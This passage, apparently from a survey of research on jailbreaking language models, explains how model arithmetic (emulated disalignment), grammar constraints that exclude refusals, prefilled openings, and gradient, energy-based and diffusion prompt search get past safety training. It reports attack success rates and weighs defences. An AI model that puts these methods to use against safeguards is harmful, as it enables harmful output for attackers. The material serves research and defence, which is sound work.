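Pairing the base model with the safer model produces the more harmful result, which is consistent with the backfire claim. But most of the compliance comes from the base model before any reversal, and using a strongly aligned model instead of a weakly aligned one adds only five points.

The experiments on released models, all with about 7 billion parameters, show a similar balance. The figures below average the harmful rate over three datasets, two automatic judges, and both harmful and harmless questions. Every model except the aligned one in the last column received instructions to act maliciously:

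| Family | Aligned model | Base model | Base model contrasted with itself | Base model contrasted with aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 5.5% | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama 2 | 2.1% | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 11.1% | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 9.0% | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

Emulated disalignment, in the last column, had the highest harmful rate in 43 of the 48 combinations of model family, dataset, judge and question type. According to the abstract, it doubles the harmfulness of base models, but in these averages the factor ranges from 1.6 to 2.1.

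The fourth column is the most useful comparison. It subtracts the predictions of the same base model under benign instructions, so it involves no aligned model. This subtraction alone produced between 14% and 67% of the total increase, and the aligned model contributed the remaining 6 to 10 percentage points. All of these baselines are training-free, so the 43 wins don't show that the method beats fine-tuning a model to be harmful.

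Three of the families share a vocabulary, so base models could also be tested with aligned models from other families. Llama 2's aligned model was the safest of the three in the table above, so if the backfire claim is right, it should also be the most dangerous partner. It was the most dangerous partner for the Llama 1 and Llama 2 base models, but by less than two points. For the Alpaca base model, Alpaca's own aligned version was slightly more dangerous, although it was the least safe of the three. An aligned model's relation to the base model seems to matter at least as much as its safety.

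### The sweep over alignment strength

Released models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of alignment, so *Emulated Disalignment* also includes a controlled experiment. The researchers aligned seven copies of one fine-tuned model, varying the strength of the safety reward from 1/8 to 8 relative to the KL penalty. They applied the reversal to each copy at several values of a. For comparison, they trained seven copies directly against the safety reward. A separate reward model scored the safety of all the replies.

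Over most of the range, the results support the backfire claim. The more strongly aligned a copy was, the more harmful it became after reversal, and raising *a* above 1 amplified the effect. Reversal also produced more harmful replies than direct training did, which is surprising because it is meant to approximate that training.

At the strongest settings, however, emulated disalignment fell far behind direct training, and values of a above 1 made it perform worse. It often failed by producing very short replies, which left little room for harmful content. The exact formula applies to whole replies, but the method rescales the probabilities at each token. The researchers suspect that this approximation becomes inaccurate when the two models differ greatly. Only a weak reversal, with a around 1/4, still worked well at these settings.

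This is the most direct test of the backfire claim so far in this literature, and it supports a limited version of the claim. Up to a point, pushing a model harder toward a safety reward gives an attacker a better signal to reverse. But "better aligned" has a narrow meaning here, because the copies differed only in how hard training pushed them toward one fixed reward, and the reward model that scored them learned from the same dataset. A developer could also improve alignment by making refusals deeper or more discriminating, which the sweep doesn't test. The argument for the broader alignment paradox doesn't depend only on this formula.

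The method also requires the base model, so anyone who can use it already has a model without safety training. The researchers accept this practical limit and present their method as a way to make base models more harmful than a jailbroken aligned model would be.

### Jailbreaking as forecast aggregation

*Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (Lu, Guo and Kong, 2026) gives a more general account of why this arithmetic works and where it fails. The paper treats a language model as a forecaster of the next token, and safety training as a systematic distortion of its forecasts. The attacker estimates what the large model would have predicted without the distortion by using the difference between a small unaligned model and a small aligned one to correct the large model's forecast.

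The best correction depends on the measure of forecasting error. Under cross-entropy, the usual measure in training language models, the best correction is the multiplication rule used in DExperts and weak-to-strong jailbreaking. Under squared error, it is to add the difference between the two small models' probabilities. Lu and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, either rule brings the forecast closer to the undistorted one by at least the distance between the small models' forecasts.

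This does not prove the backfire claim. Stronger alignment opens a larger distance and so guarantees a larger improvement, but the improvement is measured from the aligned model, which stronger alignment has also moved further from the target. The target is always the model as it would have been without safety training. Alignment can backfire only when a method overshoots that target, as emulated disalignment does.

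Multiplication becomes unstable when probabilities are tiny. If the small aligned model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the small unaligned model gives it one in ten thousand, the rule multiplies that token's probability by 100, although both estimates may be little more than noise. Lu and colleagues therefore combined the two rules, multiplying to suppress tokens and adding to promote them.

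They tested the combined rule and the older rules on two newer models. Against Llama 3.3 70B, the combined rule was competitive with the others. Against gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025 with stronger safety training, every older rule succeeded less than 30% of the time. The combined rule did much better, but it only matched the success rate of its small unaligned helper, so an attacker who cared only about getting an answer could have used the helper alone.

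It is easier to check whether the attack recovers the large model's ability in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. Lu and colleagues used a Llama 3.1 70B model that other researchers had trained to refuse mathematics questions. On medium-difficulty problems from a competition dataset, the combined rule answered 55% correctly, compared with 37% for the helper and 52% for the original model before it was trained to refuse. The method can therefore recover a large model's skill, but this refusal was artificial, added to a finished model by light fine-tuning, and may be easier to undo than full safety training.

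### The same arithmetic as a defence

Lu and colleagues point out that their correction can also make an unsafe model safer. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues had built a defence of this kind in *SafeInfer* (AAAI 2025). *SafeInfer* uses a model fine-tuned to give harmful answers, which weak-to-strong jailbreaking also needs. For each token, the method takes the higher of the harmful and protected models' probabilities, rescales the results and subtracts a fraction of them from the protected model's predictions, so that the tokens the harmful model favours lose the most.

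The full system also adds a vector to the protected model's activations, but the subtraction accounts for most of the reduction in harmful replies. On AdvBench, the share of harmful replies from Llama 2 fell from 20% to 1.9% with the subtraction alone, to 14.6% with the vector alone and to 2.7% with both. For Mistral 7B, the full system cut the share from 65% to 21.5%. Two related defences did nearly as well on Llama 2. SafeDecoding, which raises the probability of tokens that begin safety warnings, cut the share to 4.9%, and Self-CD, which contrasts a model's predictions with and without a safety instruction, cut it to 3.3%.

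Attackers and defenders can use the same mathematics to combine models' predictions. A company that hosts a model can apply such a defence to every reply, but someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave it out, so protection for those models has to be built into the weights.

In *Strategic Deflection*, Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) tried to build that protection. They argue that training a model to recover and refuse later in its reply doesn't help much if an attacker can suppress refusals at every token, so they taught models to give a safe answer to a related question instead. For example, if an attacker forces a model to begin a cooperative reply about how to steal from a museum, the model might go on to explain how museums protect their collections. They trained the models on pairs of replies to harmful requests. Both replies in a pair began with the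 same cooperative words, but one went on to help and the other deflected, and the models learned to prefer the deflection.

They tested the defence against an attack that both forces a cooperative opening and suppresses words of refusal:

| Model | Original | With Strategic Deflection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.6% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89.3% | 8.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 13.1% |

Qi and colleagues' deeper refusal training left Llama 2 at 59.4% under the same attack. Deflection lowered the models' scores only slightly on four short tests of general ability, and they still refused most harmful requests when nobody was manipulating their logits. The training algorithm also mattered. On the same data, direct preference optimisation, a more common method, left Llama 3.2 at 72.6%.

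Rachidy and colleagues didn't test deflection against attacks that combine several models. It might hold up against weak-to-strong jailbreaking, in which the small models mostly control the opening, although a strong enough control term could keep pushing toward harmful content. Emulated disalignment could be harder to defend against because it reverses the difference between an aligned model and its base model, and both deflection and deeper refusal training extend that difference further into the reply. A defence that works well against forced openings could therefore help this attack.

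## Rules on the form of the output

Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a fixed rule on the output's format, whereas attribute classifiers and combined models usually only make some tokens less likely.

### From a format to a mask

Developers usually specify the format with a schema, which lists the fields a reply must contain and the type of value each one holds. Most schemas describe JSON, a standard way of writing data as named fields. Software then compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output. AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models* describes this process on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. Bedrock first checks that it supports every feature in the schema. It then compiles the grammar, which can take a few minutes, and stores it for later requests.

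While the model generates text, the program works out which tokens could come next and still leave a way to finish with a valid output. It leaves their logits alone and sets all the others to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of zero. Engineers call this pattern of permitted and blocked tokens a mask. Softmax also rescales what is left, so a permitted token w ends up with

p_mask(w) = p(w) / Σ p(v), summing over the permitted tokens v

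Checking tens of thousands of tokens against the grammar at every step would be slow. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) describes how Outlines, a widely used tool from 2023, avoids much of this work by indexing the vocabulary. Looking up the permitted tokens then adds little to the running time.

A mask guarantees a valid form, but it can make the content worse. Suppose a model begins a reply with opening A 90% of the time and with opening B 10% of the time. Only 1% of what it would write after A fits the format, while everything it would write after B fits. Without the mask, about 92% of the model's valid replies would therefore begin with B. But the mask permits both openings, because either can lead to a valid text, so the model still chooses A 90% of the time and is then forced into a continuation that would otherwise be very unlikely.

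*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that constraints can make generated programs less correct. It argues that constrained decoding does harm when three sets of programs don't match: those the model is likely to write, those the developer wants and those the constraint permits. ("Alignment" in the title refers to this match, not to safety.) A similar mismatch causes the safety problem, because a constraint may exclude the reply that safety training made most likely.

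### Why software depends on constraints

A program that expects valid JSON may crash if a reply is missing a bracket, even though a person could still understand it. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), which introduced structured outputs for Claude models, warned that one formatting error can cause a chain of failures in an application. The feature's documentation, *Structured outputs*, says that constrained decoding prevents faults such as invalid syntax, missing fields and inconsistent data types. Agents, which are models that act by calling other software, need this reliability even more because every tool call must match the format the tool accepts.

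Developers can use the same mask to enforce safety rules. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) studies a system in which a guardian model judges whether a request is harmful and passes its advice to the main model. Advice alone doesn't guarantee a refusal, but if a mask forces the first tokens of a refusal whenever the guardian labels a request harmful, the main model refuses with probability 1. The paper proves that the system then has the same risk as one that blocks those requests outright. It also has the same false alarms, because it refuses every harmless request that the guardian mislabels.

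Output that follows a rule about form can still be unsafe. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) extends constrained decoding to models that refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. The paper warns that someone could misuse the method to produce valid but malicious tool calls or database queries.

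### When the format has no room for a refusal

Suppose that an aligned model receives a harmful request and would open its reply in one of three ways:

| Opening | Normal probability | Probability when the format excludes a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.97 | 0 |
| First alternative | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Second alternative | 0.01 | 0.33 |

The mask divides the two remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.03, which makes both alternatives about 33 times more likely. The rule shows what the model would output if it could not refuse.

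Training that only moves probability onto refusals gives no protection once a format excludes them. If further training raised the probability of a refusal to 0.9997 and left the alternatives at 0.0002 and 0.0001, the mask would still produce 0.67 and 0.33. Such training doesn't make the outcome worse either, so this weakness is not evidence for the backfire claim. The result depends entirely on the alternatives, which might be harmful, harmless or incoherent. Many ordinary formats include a free-text field, where a model can still refuse.

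Zhang, Li and colleagues tested attacks based on output constraints against 13 models on five benchmarks in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, presented at the CCS security conference in November 2026. Without filters, the attacks' average success rates against four flagship models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranged from 94.3% to 99.5%. Existing filters only partly reduced the attacks' success.

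In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) studied requests for malicious programs. Across two benchmarks, grammar constraints raised the average success rate from 55% to 82% on five models the researchers ran themselves, and from 22% to 67% on five hosted models. By a stricter measure, which counts only code that does what was requested, the rate rose from 37% to 55% on the first group and from 11% to 37% on the second.

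The gap between the two measures matters because broken or irrelevant code is little use to an attacker. On Llama 3 8B, the ordinary success rate rose from 54% to 67%, while the stricter one fell from 35% to 33%. A language model judged the replies on both measures and agreed with human labels on 87% and 85% of 100 sampled replies. Judging errors alone are unlikely to explain the large increases on the hosted models, but small differences between models could easily be noise.

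Instructions can create a similar problem even without a mask. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) gave 14 models multiple-choice questions in which every option was unsafe and none was a refusal. The models often became less likely to refuse, although they were free to ignore the options. Safety training apparently teaches some models to refuse in particular kinds of reply, and they refuse less reliably when the task calls for another kind.

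### Openings written by the caller

The simplest constraint is a fixed opening. Some services let the caller write the first words of the model's reply, a feature known as prefill, and the model then continues from there. This works like a mask that permits exactly one token at each of the first few steps. For a request x and a fixed opening o, the model draws the rest of its reply, r, from

p(r | x, o)

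This expression doesn't include the probability that the model would have chosen the opening o itself. If safety training made an opening very unlikely, that protection disappears when the caller supplies the opening. Because of shallow refusal, the rest of the reply may have little protection. Unlike a grammar, though, a fixed opening constrains only the first few words, so the model can still refuse later in the reply.

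Anthropic's *Prefill Claude’s response*, an earlier guide for developers, recommended prefilling for skipping introductory remarks, producing JSON and keeping a character consistent in role-play. It noted that a few prefilled sentences could greatly improve performance in some cases. Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature from its newer models. Kien Do, a software developer at TrendAI Research, dates the removal to Claude 4.6 and links the security risk of prefilling to shallow refusal. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, requests with a prefilled reply return an error on these models, as they already did on Claude Fable 5.

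Anthropic has also restricted a related control that let developers require the model to call a tool. Claude Fable 5 accepted such requests, but Fable 5.1 rejects them. So does Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. The model can now reply in words instead. Developers can still require any tool call to match a schema, and can still request structured output. Both guides treat the restriction as a compatibility issue, so the restriction isn't evidence that Anthropic made the change for safety.

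Some other services still let the caller write the start of the model's response, and *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, in the documentation for LiteLLM, a library that connects software to many providers, lists services that do. A provider can't remove this feature from an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model controls the text it continues.

The withdrawal of prefill also caused problems for developers with no interest in jailbreaks. Some programs ended a conversation with an assistant message because of how they stored its history. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), such conversations led to silent failures or malformed requests on the newer Claude models. Agno, which makes software for building agents, fixed this by automatically adding a final user message. Developers who used prefill to control the format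 can switch to structured outputs or written instructions. Structured outputs also constrain the model, usually in more detail than prefill, so a safe way to refuse is still necessary.

Some models also resist response openings that someone else has written for them. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, identified between 9% and 35% of the openings that went against its preferences, with no false alarms. Models often returned to their usual answer without mentioning that the opening wasn't their own. An unusual style mainly affected whether a model noticed the opening, while a conflict with its preferences mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. Because the model missed at least 65% of the openings that went against its preferences, a service can't rely on detection alone.

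### Defences and their costs

A hosted service can check the constraint together with the prompt, because a filter that reads only the prompt misses what the format requires. A service could inspect each new schema once, when it compiles the grammar, so regular users would notice little delay. But a harmless schema can serve a harmful purpose when combined with a particular prompt, so a joint check has to run on every request. This costs money and adds delay, and long schemas are hard for a filter to interpret. Joint checks can also penalise legitimate work, because, as *When Grammar Guides the Attack* points out, a safety audit that asks a model to assess harmful text can look the same as an attack.

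Another defence is to allow a refusal in every format. In the worked example, the refusal would then keep its probability of 0.97. Zhang, Li and colleagues propose reserving refusal tokens that no grammar can block. *When Choices Become Risks* found that, for multiple-choice questions, measures such as adding a refusal option lowered the attack success rate for several of the more capable models.

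A service can also report a refusal outside the text of the reply. On Claude Opus 5.5, separate safety classifiers can decline a request, and the service then reports a refusal in a status field instead of returning a normal reply. An honest developer has to write code for this case, even though schemas are meant to make every reply predictable. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, if a refusal arrives partway through a reply, the developer has to show the user a suitable message, remove or change the refused turn before continuing, and pay for the tokens generated so far. A false alarm can therefore interrupt an automated process and add to its cost.

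Someone running an open-weight model can remove checks and reserved refusals, so protection for these models again has to come from training. Qi and colleagues' deeper refusal training only helps if the format allows the words of a refusal. A strict grammar may also block the token that ends a reply, so the model can't stop early.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested another form of training, called Circuit Breakers, which redirects harmful internal activations while the model is writing. On 50 harmful requests to Llama 3 8B, it reduced the success rate of one constraint-based attack from 84% to 32%. When the researchers combined the constraint with a prompt-based attack, the success rate fell only from 94% to 78%. On ordinary structured output, the training reduced the share of valid replies by no more than two percentage points at any level of difficulty.

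Zhang, Lu and Li instead trained models to behave safely within the format. For each of 2,000 malicious requests, they showed the models a refusal, a harmful program and five unrelated, harmless programs. They trained the models to prefer the refusal to the harmless programs, and the harmless programs to the harmful one. When the format excludes a refusal, the harmless programs become the most likely alternative. They used several harmless programs because a constraint could more easily exclude a single fixed response.

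The table compares this method with standard refusal training. Success rates are averages over two benchmarks with the output constrained, and the coding score is the average share of ordinary programming problems that the model solves on its first try:

| Model | Attack success, original | Standard refusal training | Harmless-code training | Coding score, original | Coding score, harmless-code training |
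|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% | 68.6% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% | 53.7% | 46.9% |

An attacker who could revise the constraint up to ten times had success rates between 4% and 13% on individual benchmarks. Without any constraint, the trained Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3 models fulfilled only 2% and 5% of harmful requests, but Qwen2.5 7B fulfilled 23%, four times as many as under the constraint. All three models are small, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

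The loss of coding ability varied. Llama 3's score fell by almost seven points, but standard refusal training lowered it even more, so the harmless-code examples probably weren't the main cause. The coding score doesn't measure the effect of misclassifying an honest request as malicious. When that happens, a user whose format excludes refusals could receive a valid program that does something unrelated, with no indication that the model had declined the request.

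## Searching for prompts with controlled text generation

Prompt search uses a program to find input wording that makes a chosen reply likely. It leaves the model unchanged, whereas attribute classifiers, combined models and format rules all change how a model generates its reply. Researchers first used this kind of search to attack text classifiers, then to study the knowledge stored in language models, and then to attack language models.

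### From swapped characters to GCG

Text is hard to search because it has no in-between values. A passage of 20 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, allows about a million single-token changes, and testing each one takes a run of the model. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a shortcut while trying to make a classifier mislabel news articles. The numbers that stand for each character or token, together with the gradient of the loss (a measure of how far the output is from a target), give an estimate for any swap:

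estimated change in loss = (new token's numbers − old token's numbers) · gradient

Suppose the current token's vector is (1, 0) and the gradient of the loss is (2, −1). Replacing the token with one at (0, 1) changes the vector by (−1, 1), so the estimated change in loss is −3. The estimate is −1 for a token at (1, 1) and +2 for one at (2, 0). A program minimizing the loss would therefore try (0, 1) first. Ranking every possible swap this way takes only one forward and one backward pass through the model. However, the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. Later methods therefore use the ranking to choose a shortlist, then compute the actual loss for each candidate on it.

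HotFlip fooled the classifier by changing about 4% of an article's characters on average, while people's accuracy on the changed articles fell by less than two percentage points. Swapping whole words while preserving the meaning was much harder, and the method found adversarial versions of only 2% of the film-review sentences tested.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a single sequence of tokens that would work as an attack on any input. They tested three models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where it did, adding one word cut the models' average accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%, although the search had used only two of them. The same study produced the attack on GPT-2 that the PPLM team later countered. Wallace and colleagues pointed out that universal triggers make attacks much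 easier, because one person can find a trigger and anyone can then use it. The triggers also showed which words the models had learned to treat as shortcuts.

Two members of that team then helped write *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which used the search for a harmless purpose, to find out what models had learned in pretraining. Handwritten questions can underestimate this, because a small change in wording can make a model miss a fact it could otherwise supply. Prompts found by search produced the right answer to 43.3% of factual questions, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier method that used a single prompt. The best prompt for judging the sentiment of film reviews contained the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". A gradient search tends to produce such gibberish whenever its objective doesn't reward readable text, whether or not it is used for an attack.

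Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, described their greedy coordinate gradient method, GCG, as a simple extension of AutoPrompt. GCG searches for a string to add to a harmful request, and its loss is

L = −log p(compliant opening | request + added string)

The objective covers only the opening of the reply because, when refusal is shallow, a model that starts to comply usually continues. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps at every position in the string, measures the exact loss for a random selection of them, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. AutoPrompt chooses one position first and considers swaps only there. To find a string that works for many requests, GCG adds up the losses over several requests, and also over several models if the string needs to transfer to other models.

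This small difference mattered a lot on Llama 2 7B, where GCG's string succeeded on 84% of new requests and AutoPrompt's on 35%. But on Vicuna 7B, which had weaker safety training, both reached 98%. AutoPrompt ran inside the same procedure for combining requests, which improved its results somewhat. Even so, AutoPrompt, a search method designed to study a model's knowledge, could break a weakly protected model without GCG's improvement.

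In 2023, Zou and colleagues also tested strings found on open models against hosted ones. At least one of several strings worked for 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9% of requests to GPT-4, but for only 2.1% of requests to Claude 2. They suggest that the strings transferred well to the GPT models because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's output. Running the search for longer eventually made transfer worse, as the strings became too specialised to the models used to find them. When GPT-3.5 still refused, one of the researchers reworded the request by hand, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and the model then complied with nearly all of the remaining requests.

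### Energy functions and COLD decoding

Researchers in controllable generation had a similar problem. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it struggles to write the middle of a story whose ending is already fixed. Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, turned each requirement into an energy function, a score that is low when a text meets the requirement. They then added the energies up, with a weight λ for each:

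E(y) = λ₁ · E₁(y) + λ₂ · E₂(y) + …

p(y) ∝ exp(−E(y))

Suppose one draft has a weighted energy of 1 for fluency and 4 for a required keyword, and a second draft has energies of 2 and 1. Their totals are 5 and 3, so the second draft is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable. This is the same reweighting as in the methods that act on logits, because adding energies multiplies probabilities. But the energies score a whole text at once, so later parts can influence earlier ones.

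COLD stands for "constrained decoding with Langevin dynamics", and the method has four steps:

1. The program replaces each token with a full list of logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. This "soft" text is a blend of many possible texts, and unlike real text it can change gradually.
2. It computes the total energy of the soft text and the gradient of that energy.
3. It moves the logits a small step in the direction that lowers the energy, adds random noise and repeats the process many times. With ỹ for the soft text, η for the step size and ε for the noise, the update is ỹ ← ỹ − η · ∇E(ỹ) + ε.
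4. It turns the result into real text. At each position, a language model proposes its most likely next tokens, and the program picks the one that scores highest in the soft text.

The third step is the Langevin dynamics. Without noise, the program would settle in the nearest low point, even if much better texts existed elsewhere. The noise helps it escape and also makes repeated runs produce different texts. The fourth step is necessary because the requirements compete, and the most probable tokens in the soft text may not form a readable sentence.

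Qin and colleagues used COLD to write text containing given keywords, to fill in the missing middle of a story and to revise a story after a change in its events. On the missing-middle task, raters scored COLD's stories 2.96 for overall coherence, compared with 2.87 for an earlier gradient method and 2.70 for a model given only the beginning. The gain was modest, but the method needed no training, and a user could switch tasks by changing the energies.

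### COLD-Attack

Qin also worked on COLD-Attack, in which Guo and colleagues keep COLD's algorithm and add an energy term for the target model's compliance with a harmful request. Only this term distinguishes the attack from ordinary controllable generation, and COLD already has a similar one. To fill in the blank in "The _ has eight legs", COLD lowers −log p(later text | earlier text). COLD-Attack replaces the fixed ending of the sentence with the first words of a compliant reply from the target, and so lowers −log p(compliant opening | prompt).

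| Energy | Low when | Use in COLD decoding | Use in COLD-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later text | A model finds a fixed continuation likely | Leading up to a known ending | Making the target comply |
| Fluency | The text matches a language model's predictions | Readable output | A readable prompt |
| Wording | Chosen words appear | Required keywords | Setting the prompt's tone |
| Similarity | The text stays close to an original | Revising a story with few changes | Paraphrasing a request |

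The table below gives the 2024 results on Llama 2 7B, for attacks that add text after the request. GPT-4 judged the replies, and perplexity measures how unnatural the prompts were:

| Method | Success by keyword | Success by GPT-4 judge | Perplexity | Minutes per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 4% | 4% | – | – |
| Universal triggers | 24% | 20% | 8,962 | 5 |
| GCG | 90% | 68% | 5,740 | 235 |
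| GCG with a fluency penalty | 82% | 28% | 1,142 | 242 |
| COLD-Attack | 92% | 66% | 25 | 15 |

COLD-Attack matched GCG's success with far more natural prompts. It was also faster, averaging about 20 minutes per request across four models on one V100, an older Nvidia processor, compared with 3.2 hours for GCG. GCG is slow because it tests a large batch of token swaps at every step, whereas COLD-Attack converts its soft text into tokens only once.

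The comparison slightly favors COLD-Attack. It produced eight attempts per request and GPT-4 picked the best, while GCG produced one. The test had only 50 requests, so the gap between 66% and 68% is a single request. The researchers also left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that usually come before a conversation. GCG stopped as soon as a reply contained no refusal phrase, which helps explain why it scored 100% by keyword on Mistral 7B but only 42% with the GPT-4 judge. COLD-Attack scored 90% with the same judge.

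Controlling other properties of the prompt also revealed weaknesses that a single style of attack would miss. Attacks with a positive tone worked better than negative ones on Llama 2 (58% versus 40%), but worse on Mistral (60% versus 90%). When the program rewrote the whole request instead of adding to it, 74% of its versions succeeded on Llama 2. Only 4% of plain paraphrases by GPT-4 did, so ordinary rewording does not explain the program's success rate.

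### Why fluency matters to defenders

Perplexity is based on the average probability that a language model gives each token of a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)), summing over the L tokens

A perplexity of 25 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 25 equally likely tokens. GCG's prompts have a perplexity of 5,740, much higher than that of almost anything a person would write. A company can measure perplexity with a small model and reject unusual prompts before the main model processes them. This defence is among those that need the least compute, but fluent attacks largely defeat it.

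*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already produced triggers that looked natural to people, and warned that attacks could be harder to detect than researchers had thought. For a while, defenders still benefited from a trade-off between an attack's fluency and its success. In the table, adding a fluency penalty to GCG cut its judged success from 68% to 28% and still left its prompts with very high perplexity. COLD-Attack mostly removed that trade-off on the models it was tested on.

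Defenders can't simply make the filter stricter, because unusual text is often harmless. In one 2026 test, researchers set the threshold at a level that would flag a tenth of ordinary user prompts. Once attacks read like normal writing, a defender has to judge what the user is requesting, which takes more time and computation than measuring how unusual the text is.

### Sampling prompts instead of searching for them

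Some later work searched for prompts by altering a model's activations. In *Layer-Wise Perturbations via Sparse Autoencoders for Adversarial Text Generation*, Shu, Kosuga and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to break Llama 2's activations into separate features. They strengthened the features that were most active in known attack prompts, then converted the altered activations back into words. They reported that the effect varied between prompts and layers, and said they had not shown that it carries over to larger models.

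Diffusion language models start with a text made of blanks and fill it in over several steps, in any order. An ordinary language model learns the probability of a reply given a prompt, p(y | x), but an attacker needs the probability of a prompt given a reply, p(x | y). A diffusion model learns the probability of the two together, p(x, y), so it can generate either one from the other. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) does this through inpainting, which holds a harmful reply fixed while the model fills in a prompt that could have led to it. This is the same missing-text task as in COLD, but a diffusion model can do it without gradient search.

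Inpainting never consults the target while writing prompts. It works because the diffusion model and the target have learned from similar text, and so broadly agree on which prompts lead to which replies. If a sampled prompt has a probability α of breaking the target, the chance that at least one of N prompts does so is

1 − (1 − α)^N

As with repeated tries at a single request, a small α is enough if N is large. Safety training lowers α, so the attacker needs more samples, which is the opposite of what the backfire claim predicts.

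With 2,000 prompts per request, inpainting broke Llama 3 8B on all 100 requests tested. It also succeeded on 88% to 100% of requests to three versions of that model that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, compared with 1% to 20% for GCG. Against GPT-5, with 100 prompts per request, inpainting succeeded on 53% of requests. The next best method, which randomly changes a request's characters, succeeded on 13%, and GCG's transferred strings succeeded on 4%.

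In the GPT-5 result, a request counts as broken if any of the 100 prompts worked. If all requests were equally difficult, a 53% rate would mean that each prompt had less than a 1% chance of working, so a service that notices repeated harmful requests might catch an attacker early. GPT-5 is a 2025 model and ran with its minimum amount of reasoning, so the result may not hold for newer models or for GPT-5 when it reasons at length.

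The attack needs no special training and no access to the target's weights. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, says it requires almost no resources, and *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) describes it as a shortcut around computationally intensive token search. In the original study, diffusion models trained on more text were better attackers against the most resistant targets, so ordinary progress in these models could strengthen the attack even if nobody works on attacks. But models fine-tuned to answer questions were poor attackers, because the fine-tuning seemed to remove their ability to work backwards from a reply. Developers could therefore reduce the risk by releasing only the fine-tuned versions, though this would create some difficulty for researchers who need the base models.

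### What search adds when models write the prompts

Since 2023, attackers have also been able to use a language model to write attack prompts. In PAIR, a well-known example, one model generates a prompt and revises it based on the target's reply. PAIR needs only text from the target, and its prompts are fluent from the start.

Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, argue that such rewriting has a hidden cost. As the attacking model softens a request to get it accepted, the meaning drifts, and the target may end up answering a harmless question. Their own method keeps GCG's loop but replaces the gradient with a diffusion model, which proposes tokens that fit the text on both sides. The program then scores the candidates with a weighted sum, much like COLD's energies, that rewards a compliant opening and fluent wording. They gave every method up to an hour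 per request:

| Target | Request alone | GCG | PAIR | Inpainting | Greedy Coordinate Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4% | 0% | 4% | 23% | 85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 4% | 21% | 29% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4% | 69% | 25% | 85% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 77% | 42% | 90% | 100% |

On Mistral, PAIR's rewritten prompts succeeded less often than the plain requests, which is consistent with the argument about drift. On the two Llama models, combining fluent proposals with exact scoring clearly beat using either one alone.

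The exact figures depend heavily on the setup. The test used 48 requests and compressed copies of the targets. Without the compression, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B rises from 0% to 25%. In the inpainting study, which used a different judge and different compute limits, GCG scored 70% on the same model and inpainting scored 100%. All four targets are older open models. PAIR, a 2023 procedure, also depends on the model that writes its prompts, so its low score is weak evidence about what a strong model of late 2026 could write.

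Limited access makes search less useful to an attacker in practice. Greedy Coordinate Diffusion doesn't need gradients, but it does need the target model's probabilities for a chosen reply, which hosted services restrict. Someone who has an open model's weights can get those probabilities, but can also remove the refusals directly and then needs no special prompt. Against a hosted model, the best results here came from inpainting, in which a generative model writes the prompts without any search.

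Search is probably more useful to developers than to attackers, because developers have full access to their own models and want to find failures before anyone else does. A language model asked to write attacks will mostly produce prompts like those people have already written. Search instead follows the target model's probabilities, so it can expose weaknesses with wording that neither a person nor a language model would be likely to produce.

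## Steering vectors and the refusal direction

Anyone with white-box access to a model can change its behaviour without a special prompt by adding a steering vector to its activations as it runs. A steering vector is a direction in activation space that makes a behaviour more or less likely. PPLM computed a new gradient for every token, but a steering vector only has to be measured once, in advance.

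### Making and using a steering vector

To make the vector, researchers run the model on examples with the behaviour and on examples without it, then subtract one average from the other:

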